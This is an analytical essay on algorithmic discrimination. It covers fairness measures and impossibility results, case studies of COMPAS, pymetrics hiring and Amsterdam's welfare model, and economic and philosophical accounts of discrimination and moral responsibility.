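The simplest measure divides a group's approval rate by the highest rate among the groups. For the postcode rule this ratio is 20/80, or 0.25, and for the rent rule it is 0.5. American guidelines on hiring use 0.8 as a benchmark, known as the four-fifths rule, and Swisher explains that a lower ratio counts as evidence of disparate impact. Lenders calculate the same ratio for loans. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 on rescinding the interpretive parts of the hiring guidelines.

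A low ratio can be a matter of luck. If an employer accepts 8 of 10 men and 6 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.75, but two different decisions would have closed the gap. Investigators therefore also calculate

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two groups' approval rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *s* is the approval rate for both groups together. For the 20 applicants *z* is about 1. With 500 men and 500 women and the same rates it is about 6.9. Chance alone produces a value beyond 1.96 in either direction only one time in twenty.

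The 0.8 benchmark is a convention, and the ratio of acceptance rates can meet it when rejection rates differ widely. An employer that accepts 98 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of another passes easily at 0.92, even though it rejects the second group five times as often.

Another measure is the approval rate among people who would have repaid. Group A contains 450 such people and the rent rule approves 380 of them, or 84 per cent. Group B contains 400 and the rule approves 190, or 47.5 per cent. A reliable borrower in B is much less likely to get a loan than one in A, because more than half of B's reliable borrowers lack the clean record needed for approval.

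The bank might prefer to cite the repayment rate among the people it approved, which is 95 per cent in both groups, so approval indicates the same chance of repayment in each. The bank can calculate this rate from its own records, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. To calculate the approval rate among reliable borrowers, it has to estimate how many of those refused would have repaid, either by looking at similar customers or by lending to a random sample of people it would normally refuse.

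### The price of equal approval

If the bank insisted on equal approval rates, it could earn at most 4,000 euros, by lending to all 200 members of B with clean records and to only 200 of the 400 in A. It would have to turn away the other 200 members of A, perhaps by lot, although 190 of them would have repaid.

The bank could also raise the lower approval rate so that it approves 80 per cent of each group. Nobody with a clean record then loses a loan, but the bank has to lend to 200 members of B who don't have a clean record. Of these, 60 will default, which harms them as well as the bank, and profit falls to 3,000 euros. The table compares these rules with one that gives reliable borrowers in both groups the same chance of a loan.

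| Rule | Profit (euros) | Approved, A / B | Ratio | Repaid among approved, A / B | Approved among reliable borrowers, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 1,500 | 80% / 20% | 0.25 | 90% / 80% | 80% / 20% |
| Clean rent record | 6,000 | 80% / 40% | 0.5 | 95% / 95% | 84% / 47.5% |
| Equal approval at 40% | 4,000 | 40% / 40% | 1 | 95% / 95% | 42% / 47.5% |
| Equal approval at 80% | 3,000 | 80% / 80% | 1 | 95% / 82.5% | 84% / 82.5% |
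| Equal chance for reliable borrowers | 4,250 | 45% / 40% | 0.89 | 95% / 95% | 47.5% / 47.5% |

Under each of the last three rules, two people with the same rent record can get different answers because of their ethnicity. To apply these rules, the bank would have to know every applicant's ethnicity, and a member of A who was refused could complain of direct discrimination.

### Why the measures conflict

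None of the five rules achieves equality on all three measures, and no other rule that approves anyone could do so. To see why, count the people in one group who both get a loan and repay it. As a share of the group, this is the approval rate *s* multiplied by the repayment rate among the approved, *v*. It is also the share of the group who would repay, *p*, multiplied by the approval rate among those people, *t*. Therefore

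*s* × *v* = *p* × *t*

Under the rent rule, both sides of the equation come to 76 per cent for group A and 38 per cent for group B. Because *p* is 90 per cent in A and 80 per cent in B, the bank can equalise at most two of *s*, *v* and *t* between the groups. In the last row of the table, *v* and *t* are the same for both groups, so the ratio of their approval rates must equal the ratio of their repayment rates, 80 to 90, or 0.89.

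This conflict became famous through COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts used to estimate the risk that a defendant would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have received a higher-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that people with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Both were largely right about their figures, which measured different things.

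Later that year Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that the conflict was unavoidable for risk scores. They wanted a score to mean the same thing in every group, and they wanted the average score to be equal across groups both among people who reoffend and among people who don't. A score can do all this only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups reoffend at the same rate. In 2017 Alexandra Chouldechova derived a similar result for yes-or-no ratings:

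*w* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*)/*v*] × *t*

Here *p* is the share of a group who reoffend, *v* is the share of those rated high-risk who reoffend, *t* is the share of reoffenders who were rated high-risk, and *w* is the share of non-reoffenders who were rated high-risk. In the version of the COMPAS data that Ceccon and colleagues use, 52 per cent of Black and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If *v* and *t* were both 60 per cent in each group, a tool would wrongly rate 44 per cent of Black and 26 per cent of white non-reoffenders as high-risk. The difference in reoffending rates alone can therefore produce a gap roughly like the one ProPublica found.

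The formula applies equally to a judge who rates defendants without a computer, but it treats the recorded outcome as the true one. Data on reoffending come from arrests, and Ceccon and colleagues note that heavier policing of poorer neighbourhoods biases crime data against Black Americans. If the groups' true reoffending rates are closer together than the recorded ones, part of the conflict comes from how reoffending is recorded. Equal recorded rates at the same score would then also be weaker evidence of fairness than they appear.

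### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A court may consider whether the bank had a less discriminatory alternative, such as the rent rule. To search for one, a developer trains many candidate models with different features, labels, settings and cut-offs, then measures each model's performance and the gap between groups on data not used for training. The developer discards any model that another one beats on both measures, and someone then has to choose among the rest.

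The developer can also train the model to reduce the gap. In adversarial debiasing, the developer trains a second model to predict people's group from the first model's output, and penalises the first model during training when those predictions are correct. Alternatively, the developer can leave the model unchanged and adjust its decisions afterwards, for example by using different cut-offs for different groups.

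The first stage of the bank's search is easy because the rent rule is more profitable than the postcode rule and has a smaller gap on all three measures. Keeping the postcode rule would therefore be hard to defend. But the bank would have missed the rent rule if it had searched only the data it already held, so the best alternative may depend on data that nobody has collected yet.

The way the gap is measured affects which rules the search discards. Approving 40 per cent of each group and approving 80 per cent of each group both give an approval ratio of 1. A search that compares only profit and this ratio discards the 80 per cent rule because it earns less, even though it gives loans to 800 people instead of 400. Raising one group's approval rate can produce the same ratio as lowering the other's, so a developer who looks only at the ratio and the profit will tend to favour lowering.

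People also disagree about how much performance an alternative may give up. Sharma reports an argument that lenders need not adopt a model that fails their "business objective", however they define it, and that losing accuracy for a better ratio may count as failing. No equal-approval rule qualifies if the bank's objective is the highest possible profit, but all of them do if it is to lend without making a loss. How much an alternative gives up also depends on the rule it is compared with. Equal approval at 40 per cent earns a third less than the rent rule, but well over twice as much as the postcode rule the bank used before.

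A developer who compares hundreds of models on one sample will probably pick one whose gap between groups is small partly by chance. The developer should measure that model's gap again on fresh data, and again after the bank has started using it.

### One hiring company, many employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for 156 employers. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The system recommended applicants who resembled the employees. It did not recommend about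 42 per cent of applications, and the researchers think employers very probably rejected these applications without a human looking at them.

Across all positions, the system recommended 58.3 per cent of White and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold, and researchers from pymetrics had earlier reported a similar result. But people apply for particular jobs, and pooling the positions can hide a gap in one of them. Suppose two positions each have 100 White and 100 Black applicants. For the first, the system accepts 60 White and 40 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.67. For the second, it accepts 50 White and 60 Black applicants. The pooled ratio is 100/110, or 0.91.

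Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately, counting it as disadvantaging a group if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6 per cent disadvantaged them, and these positions received 26 per cent of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3 per cent of positions and 15 per cent of applications. If both groups had been recommended for these positions at the rate of the most successful group, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone through.

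These figures include a correction for the number of tests. Without it, the share of positions that disadvantaged Black applicants would be 17.6 per cent. The researchers expect they missed some cases, because about 60 per cent of applicants had no race on record and they had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 people reported theirs.

The games included no explicit questions about anyone's background, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. The study does not establish why gaps remained, but one plausible reason is that a job's applicants differed from the people on whom pymetrics had tested the model. The researchers could not see how the company developed its models, so they cannot say whether a less discriminatory alternative was available at a similar cost. They also could not measure how well the models picked good employees.

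They also checked whether the same applicants kept being turned down. Among people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendation. If each position had independently turned away 42 per cent of applicants, the figure would have been about 3 per cent. Among those who applied to ten, 4 per cent got none, which is also more than chance would produce. An applicant's game results stayed on file for 330 days, so one poor session could affect applications to several employers. A gap in one company's hiring does more damage if rejected applicants face much the same test elsewhere.

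For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. Repeated rejections were no more common than chance would predict. Those researchers made the invented applicants about equally appealing, which weakens the comparison, because real applicants differ in ability and some would be rejected repeatedly even by employers who judged them separately. Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics run a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 models, but someone who applied to only a few jobs could still be rejected by all of them.

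### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to measure and correct a gap before its system affected anyone. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Investigations can involve bank statements, interviews and home visits, and more than half found nothing wrong. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

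The city gave journalists the model and ran their tests on its own confidential data. The results appear in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The first version of the model produced these figures:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
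| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who had done nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Had done nothing wrong, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the last, because flags against Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The measures can disagree in this way because the two groups were recorded as worth investigating at different rates. The figures imply rates of about 60 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent for Dutch applicants in these data. However, the training labels came from caseworkers' judgements, and Lighthouse Reports warns that caseworkers may have wrongly labelled non-Dutch people more often.

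The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. It then reweighted past cases in the training data. Among people whose applications had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse among people whose applications had been in order. In tests, the gap by nationality in the chosen measure almost disappeared, but the gap in the last measure grew. So did a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked.

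When the bank replaced postcodes with rent records, all three gaps shrank together. The theorems rule out equality on every measure, but a poor rule can still improve on all of them if better information is available. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far when it compares reducing bias to a game of whack-a-mole in which reducing one kind always increases another. Amsterdam changed the weights of its old cases and added no new facts about applicants, so it had less room to improve.

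In 2023 the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Both biases were the reverse of those in the early tests. The model also flagged more people than the city had intended, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look.

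The model probably flagged too many people because its cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases counted as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people. A higher cut-off would have fixed the excess, but Lighthouse Reports found no such simple explanation for the reversal of the bias. Chance may have played a part, since there were so few applications. Whatever the cause, the model passed a fairness test on one set of applicants and failed it on the next. Before the pilot, the city had written on the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. The page, last changed in September 2025, still includes this claim, although it now lists the system as out of use.

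Some critics thought the city had been considering the wrong alternatives. A council of welfare recipients and advocates argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent and that using an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that treating nationalities equally would not guarantee equal treatment for migrant women, or for migrant women in particular districts. He asked why the city didn't build a system to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

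The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 on consultants. It went back to relying on caseworkers, even though its own analysis had found them more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. According to the Pulitzer Center, nobody had tried to correct that bias systematically, and by June 2025 the city had postponed a promised report on it several times.

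## Judging whether an efficient disparity is wrong

Suppose the bank has switched to rent records. It now approves 80 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B, has nothing against anyone in B, and knows of no rule that would earn more. People would disagree about whether the gap is wrong. Economists have worked out why a decision-maker without prejudice might treat groups differently, and philosophers have tried to establish when that wrongs someone.

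### Discrimination without hostility

In 1957 the economist Gary Becker modelled discrimination as a taste: employers give up profit to avoid hiring Black workers, even though they are as productive as white workers. Kenneth Arrow objected that competition should then drive the prejudiced employers out of business. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, describes a 1995 model by Dan Black in which they can survive. If some employers refuse to hire Black workers, a Black worker who turns down an offer faces a longer search, and so will accept lower pay. Employers with no prejudice then offer Black workers less because they can. An automated system that learns which pay offers people accept could arrive at the same policy, and its developer might notice only that wage costs had fallen.

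Edmund Phelps in 1972 and Arrow in 1973 explained how a gap can appear even if no employer has such a taste. In statistical discrimination, a decision-maker who can't observe what matters, such as how productive an applicant will be, uses group membership as a proxy for it. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, set out Phelps's version. An employer sees an applicant's test score θ, knows the average ability μ of the applicant's group, and predicts the applicant's ability *q* as

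*E*(*q* | θ) = *w*θ + (1 − *w*)μ, where *w* = σ²/(σ² + τ²)

Here σ² measures how much ability varies within the group, and τ² measures how much error the test contains. The less reliable the test, the more weight the employer puts on the group average. Suppose *w* is one half, and average ability is 60 in group A and 50 in group B. If an applicant from each group scores 70, the employer predicts an ability of 65 for the applicant from A and 60 for the applicant from B.

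Groups with equal averages can also fare differently if the test is more reliable for one of them. If both groups average 50 and *w* is 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B, a score of 70 leads to a prediction of 66 in A and 60 in B, while a score of 30 leads to 34 in A and 40 in B. These differences cancel out across the whole group, but an employer with few vacancies hires only from the top, where members of A have higher predictions. A model trained on poor data about a minority could disadvantage the minority's strongest applicants in the same way.

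In Phelps's model, employers pay each worker according to their expected productivity. Fang and Moro point out that this is not "economic discrimination", which means unequal pay for people with the same expected productivity. But employers estimate that productivity partly from the group average, so we can't judge from this definition whether using the average is fair.

### The case for letting efficiency decide

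A defender of the bank could point out that all lending rules generalise. Hinsch (2022), in *Differences That Make a Difference*, defines statistical profiling as estimating what individuals will do from the group they can be assigned to. By that definition, people who have paid their rent late are as much a group as the residents of a district. If the bank ignores information that predicts default, it will turn away more people who would have repaid and make more loans that fail, which also harms the borrowers. It may recover the losses from its other customers, some of whom are poor. The bank also didn't create the differences in income and employment behind the gap. A government can address those through schools, taxes and benefits without making lenders worse at predicting default.

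Insurers have long followed a similar principle called actuarial fairness. *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination* (Kassam and Marino, 2022) explains that it requires premiums to match each customer's expected losses as closely as possible, whatever the cause of the risk. Young men, including those who drive carefully, pay more for car insurance because young men as a group have more accidents.

Fang and Moro also describe an example by the economist Peter Norman in which treating two identical groups differently could benefit everyone. Only half the jobs require training, but employers can't see who is trained, and the best policy that treats the groups alike is to train everybody. If a planner instead trains only one group and gives it all the skilled jobs, output stays the same and the cost of training halves. The planner can use the savings to more than compensate the other group.

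This example shows that unequal treatment can be efficient for a whole society, but it doesn't justify using race, because dividing people by lottery would save just as much. Onuchic notes that theories of statistical discrimination contain almost nothing about which traits should define the groups. The example also depends on a planner paying compensation, and a bank has no reason to compensate the people it refuses.

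### What the defence leaves out

Some economists distrust the theory of statistical discrimination. In a letter quoted by Quartz, William Spriggs calls it "a constant micro-aggression" to Black economists and a model that "makes no sense". Onuchic cites Tilcsik's argument that the theory can lead people to see stereotyping as useful and acceptable. These are reasons to be careful with the theory, but the economic models offer more specific grounds for answering the defence.

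A rule can be efficient for an employer without producing anything for society. In Phelps's basic model, everyone works and total output is the same whether or not employers use group averages, which affect only who earns what. Using averages can raise output under other assumptions, for example if there are two kinds of job and assigning a worker to the wrong one wastes ability. In another variant, where workers choose how much to train, Fang and Moro report that a ban on using race generally makes the economy more efficient.

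An employer's beliefs can also be self-fulfilling. Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury modelled this, building on an idea of Arrow's. In an example with invented numbers, two groups have identical abilities. In each, 10 per cent of people will train for a skilled job in any case, another 50 per cent will train only if it greatly improves their chance of getting one, and the rest never will. Trained people pass the employer's test 80 per cent of the time and untrained people 20 per cent. The employer breaks even if half the people it hires for skilled jobs are trained.

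| Employer's belief about the group | Trained share of those who pass | Whom the employer hires | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% are trained | 86% | Everyone who passes | Training raises the chance of a skilled job from 20% to 80%, so 60% train |
| 10% are trained | 31% | Nobody | Training makes no difference to anyone's chances, so 10% train |

If the employer expects more of group A than of group B, both expectations turn out to be correct, so an auditor who checked the predictions would find no error. Yet the employer and group B would both be better off if the employer expected more of B. Hiring on these expectations is therefore efficient for the employer only if the employer treats the present level of training as fixed. A temporary hiring quota might break the pattern, although Fang and Moro find that in most such models inequality can persist even when employers meet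 the quota.

A system's own decisions can also cut off the data that would reveal its errors. A bank that refuses everyone in the south of the city gets no new repayment records from there, so it wouldn't notice if southerners became safer borrowers. Onuchic calls such situations learning traps. In one model she describes, early discrimination corrects itself if employers learn about workers from good news, but grows if they learn from bad news, until almost equal workers can expect very different careers. The employer in that model would prefer to learn from good news. Developers can often choose how their system learns, so they can't treat such a trap as unavoidable.

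Other costs fall on people whom the objective leaves out. The bank that lends by postcode would lose 3 euros on the average loan in the south. If the average borrower there would gain more than 3 euros from a loan, even after counting the harm to those who default, refusing everyone leaves the bank and the applicants worse off in total. The bank could instead break even by charging each southern borrower who repays about 3.66 euros extra. More people would get loans, but most of those paying the extra would belong to group B.

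Finally, accuracy on average does not justify the decision to an applicant whom the bank has misjudged. Of the 500 applicants in the south, 410 would have repaid. Starr (2023), in *Statistical Discrimination*, writes that the US Supreme Court has repeatedly rejected statistical generalisations about groups as a justification for otherwise illegal discrimination against individuals. She adds that practices that violate this principle are pervasive. In many fields of health care, for example, diagnostic algorithms that include race make it harder for Black patients to get care than for other patients with identical symptoms.

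Taken literally, though, this complaint would also rule out the rent rule, since some people who once paid late are now reliable. Something else must make certain misjudgements worse than others, and it can't be how useful they are to the business. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a restaurant owner with racist customers. Refusing to hire people of a certain race would protect his profits, but it still seems discriminatory.

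### Where the wrong might lie

Eidelson (2015) argues that some discrimination is wrong in itself because it shows disrespect for the personhood of the people it disfavours. Others say, similarly, that a bank should treat applicants as individuals. *Treating People as Individuals* (Eidelson 2013) argues that this means respecting their autonomy, which includes giving reasonable weight to available evidence of how they have shaped their own lives. It does not require the bank to avoid generalisations. A clean rent record is much stronger evidence of an applicant's choices than a postcode is. So a bank that could easily get rent records but relies on postcodes may wrong a careful payer, even if a bank with no better evidence would not.

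This account requires an attitude of disrespect, which a scoring model doesn't have, but an investigator can look for it in the people who adopt the model and keep using it. A manager who picks postcodes to keep out group B clearly shows disrespect. A manager probably also shows disrespect if they learn that the bank refuses members of B four times as often as members of A, hear that rent records would help, and do nothing because nobody important has complained.

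A manager who never asked about the gap is harder to judge. She may honestly believe that a system without data on ethnicity can't discriminate, or she may not care. It would help to know whether she would have investigated if the system had started refusing four-fifths of group A. If her belief was honest, there may be no disrespect anywhere under Eidelson's account, although the people in group B are no better off.

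Deborah Hellman's *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) argues that treatment is wrong if it demeans people, meaning that it expresses that they have lower moral worth and comes from someone with power or status over them. History and social convention determine whether treatment is demeaning, regardless of anyone's intentions. Kassam and Marino cite Safiya Noble's finding that Google returned pornography for searches for "Black girls" and innocuous images for "white girls". These results were demeaning even if nobody at Google intended them to be.

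It is less clear what a refused loan expresses, because the applicant sees only a polite message and doesn't know that her postcode counted against her. If a newspaper published a map showing that the refusals followed the boundaries of old redlined districts, many readers would find them insulting. A map of the Dutch insurers' surcharge for house numbers with a letter would probably only puzzle them. Hellman's account explains this difference well. It is harder to apply to a pattern that nobody has seen, since it is hard to say what a hidden calculation expresses, or to whom.

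In *A Pluralist Answer to the Question of Inequality*, Sophia Moreau identifies three ways discrimination can fail to treat some people as the equals of others: it can subordinate them unfairly, deny them deliberative freedom, or leave them without a basic good. Deliberative freedom is roughly the freedom to decide how to live without having to worry about how others will treat your race, sex or similar traits. In *The Relevance of Deliberative Freedom*, Moreau argues that both direct and indirect discrimination can take it away. A woman who leaves a women's football team off her CV because a screening system might mark her down has lost some of this freedom. The sick Black patients who missed a care programme because a model predicted spending may have gone without a basic good. Neither wrong requires a hostile attitude. Critics have asked why the list should stop at three, and whether subordination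 explains most of what makes discrimination wrong.

An account based on harm doesn't require an attitude either, but it needs a point of comparison. Under the postcode rule, 100 members of group B get loans, which is 100 more than if the bank did not exist and 100 fewer than under the rent rule. Harm alone also can't distinguish discrimination from other misfortunes, because a refusal may hurt a member of A just as much. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen defended a harm-based account in earlier work, but in *Wrongful Discrimination* (2025) he concludes that harm, disrespect and unequal social relations each explain some typical cases of direct discrimination, but explain indirect discrimination, implicit bias and algorithmic discrimination less well. He calls the prospects for a single account "bleak".

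Kassam and Marino argue that an algorithm should be judged by whether its use perpetuates or reduces racial inequality in the United States as a whole, rather than by whether its error rates are equal between groups. By this standard, using an algorithm can be wrong even if nobody intends to discriminate. The standard conflicts with actuarial fairness, under which Black customers whose health is worse because of racism would pay more for insurance.

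The conflict is sharpest in the city where job cuts in the south lower repayment equally in both groups. A bank that lends only in the north of that city is not engaged in proxy discrimination, but its rule still leaves group B with much less credit, which Kassam and Marino would count against it. The disagreement is over whether a private lender has a duty to reduce an inequality that it didn't create. People who think it does must explain how much the lender should give up, and why lenders should pay rather than taxpayers. Those who disagree have to accept that every institution in a city might have a reasonable excuse for turning the same people away.

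Proxies can also be unfair to people outside any protected group. Sloan and Warner (2019) observe in *The Proxy Problem* that proxies let one area of a person's life have consequences in another that seems unconnected, as a house number did for Dutch drivers.

### Discriminating without representing the group

Whether a system with no representation of a group can discriminate against it depends on what it means to disadvantage someone "because of" a trait. The motivational view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it, requires the trait to be among the decision-maker's reasons, while the explanatory view requires only that the trait be part of what caused the disadvantage.

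A common test for causes is to ask whether the bank would have approved a woman from group B if she had belonged to group A. This requires deciding what else would have been different. If she had belonged to A but lived at the same address in the south, the bank would still have refused her. If she had been born into A, she would have had an 80 per cent chance of living in the north and getting the loan. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Lily Hu argues that choosing between such comparisons may presuppose an answer to whether someone was treated a certain way because of the trait. The paired tests of language models involve the same choice, because they change a name and keep the rest of the application fixed.

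On the motivational view, a scoring model that receives only postcodes can't discriminate by ethnicity. Language models are harder to classify because editing experiments by Karvonen and Marks suggest that internal representations of race and gender influence some models' decisions. Even if the models didn't treat race as a reason, neither do people in many cases of implicit bias. Anyone who counts implicit bias as direct discrimination because a representation of the group caused the outcome should probably say the same about these models, unless they think only beings with minds can discriminate.

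Gabbrielle Johnson's *Algorithmic Bias* (2021) compares human implicit bias with bias in machine learning, and argues that both can emerge from apparently harmless ways of processing information. Both work through proxies, so neither requires an explicit belief about the group. For example, a loan officer who has learned to distrust certain streets could make the same decisions as a colleague who is prejudiced against group B, even if the officer never thinks about B. Johnson adds that relying less on proxies can make the judgements of both people and programs less accurate, and that this dilemma has no purely algorithmic solution.

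This comparison requires distinguishing bias against a group from an opinion about streets. If both ethnic groups became evenly spread across the city, a bank that had used postcodes only because they tracked ethnicity would drop them the next time it trained its model, because the repayment rate would be the same in every district. In the city with the job cuts, retraining would leave the postcode rule unchanged. The two cases differ in how training responds to the groups, which an investigator could miss by examining only the finished formula or the beliefs of the bank's staff.

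In *Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Bert Heinrichs proposes his own definition of discrimination and rejects the general claim that automated decisions make it worse. He worries that opaque systems could undermine the moral debate through which a society decides what should count as discrimination, but he also thinks algorithms may help reveal hidden forms of it. Someone who would not call a blind model discriminatory could still conclude that the bank harms or subordinates group B.

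### Comparing the system with human deciders

People are often unaware of their own reasons too. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen showed this in *Constructed Criteria* (2005) with experiments on hiring for jobs associated with one sex, such as police chief. Participants decided that the job required whatever qualifications the applicant of the preferred sex happened to have, rather than seeing male and female applicants as having different strengths. This resembles how the language model treated a janitor's high income as a strength or a sign of fraud depending on his ethnicity. The discrimination disappeared when participants committed to the criteria before learning the applicants' sex.

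A scoring model also fixes its criteria in advance. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that, with suitable regulation, algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. Investigators can examine the outcome the developer chose to predict and the data used for training. They can also change one input and run the model again. They can't rerun a manager's decision this way, and the manager may sincerely give a false explanation for it.

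The St George's case supports the argument because Collier could test the admissions program, but the human selectors at other London medical schools were never tested this way. An experimenter can also give a language model the same application many times, which would not work with a manager, who would remember it.

But investigators often lack full access, as in the Deliveroo and pymetrics cases. Even full access isn't always enough, since Amsterdam's tests of its own model did not predict how the model would treat new applicants. And a language model's written reasons may be no more reliable than a manager's.

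Kleinberg and colleagues are therefore most convincing about scoring models whose developers keep the training data and let outsiders test them. They give no reason to assume that an unaudited model is fairer than a person. The contrast with people is also less complete than it seems, because economists run paired tests on employers too. These tests can reveal a company's overall pattern but seldom explain an individual decision.

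People have two further advantages over a scoring model. A manager who sees figures on her past decisions may recognise that something is wrong and change her behaviour, while a model stays the same until somebody alters it. Managers at different companies also have different prejudices, whereas a shared model can lead all of them to reject the same applicant.

### Questions for whoever judges the decision

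Someone can judge the bank's refusal without settling all these disputes, but they should be able to answer the following questions.

1. Who benefits from the rule's efficiency? Preventing loans that would fail can help borrowers as well as the bank. A rule that only moves money from one group to another has much less in its favour.
2. Did earlier decisions of the same kind help to create the difference between the groups, and would the bank notice if the difference disappeared?
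3. What could the bank have found out about this applicant herself, and at what cost?
4. Who knew about the gap, and what did they do about it? Would they have accepted an equally large gap that disadvantaged the other group?
5. What did the applicant lose, and could she get it elsewhere? Being refused medical care is usually worse than being refused a loan of 5,000 euros, and a refusal matters more if other institutions use the same system.
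6. What is the right comparison? A bank can't defend its system merely by showing that it is fairer than the loan officers it replaced, if the bank also knew of a better rule.

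## Deciding who is morally responsible

Suppose the bank still lends by postcode and refuses a loan to a woman from group B who lives in the south of the city and has always paid her rent on time. The bank could have bought rent records cheaply, and a fair-minded observer concludes that the refusal wronged her. She wants to know whom to blame, which is a different question from whom she could sue. The scoring model can't understand what happened to her, and the people who built it have never heard of her.

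### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person can be blamed for a harm only if they had control over what caused it and were in a position to know what they were doing. A cashier who empties the till at gunpoint knows what she is doing but lacks control. A cook may have control without the knowledge, for example when serving poisonous mushrooms that the supplier labelled as safe.

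Trystan Goetze applies both conditions to automated lending in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog. No person controls the decision if a computer makes it without anyone's approval, and nobody has the required knowledge if nobody can predict it.

Everyone involved in refusing the woman can offer an excuse of this kind. The developer chose the features long before she applied and did not notice a gap between ethnic groups. The manager who bought the model left individual decisions to it. The model only turned numbers into a score.

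### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, and an operator who uses it accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. If a candle burns down a house, the owner is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias thinks learning machines upset this arrangement because their behaviour changes after they leave the factory. One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The argument runs roughly as follows:

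1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough knowledge of its behaviour and enough control over it.
2. Nobody can predict or control the particular actions of a machine that keeps learning while in use.
3. Therefore nobody is responsible for those actions.

Matthias adds that society can't realistically give up such machines, so it has to deal with the gap.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that:

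1. It is wrong to use a weapon in war unless we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible for what an autonomous weapon chooses to do, unless they were negligent, and the commanding officer does not control its choices.
3. The weapon is not responsible either, because nobody can punish it.
4. Therefore it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too immature to be held morally responsible for what they do.

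Neither argument transfers easily to the bank. Sparrow's argument is about a machine that acts on its own reasons. He accepts that a weapon that is merely hard to predict is like long-range artillery, and that the officer who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. A scoring model is much more like the artillery. Matthias's second premise best fits machines that learn while they work, but many scoring models stay fixed after training. Developers can test these models on thousands of applications before the first customer applies.

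Matthias rejects the reply that a manufacturer may at least know how its machines behave on average, because a statistic, such as 97 per cent of lifts running close to their best performance, does not guarantee that a particular lift will avoid a mistake. This is a reasonable answer to the stranded executive, but the complaint against the bank is largely about a statistic. Although the developer could not have known that this woman would apply, it could have known that the model would approve far more of group A than of group B.

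Himmelreich (2019) challenges the premise about control, arguing that commanders do control whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, and that people can be responsible because they are in command. Similarly, a bank manager doesn't choose which applicants the model refuses, but she decided to use it and could stop its refusals by withdrawing it.

### When ignorance is no excuse

People can also be to blame for not knowing something. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discusses a doctor who injures a premature baby with a treatment that a recent medical journal has shown to be dangerous. The doctor did not know this because he had not kept up with the journals. If we blame him, we blame him for that earlier failure. For the bank and its developer, the earlier failure would be launching the model without measuring the gap between groups.

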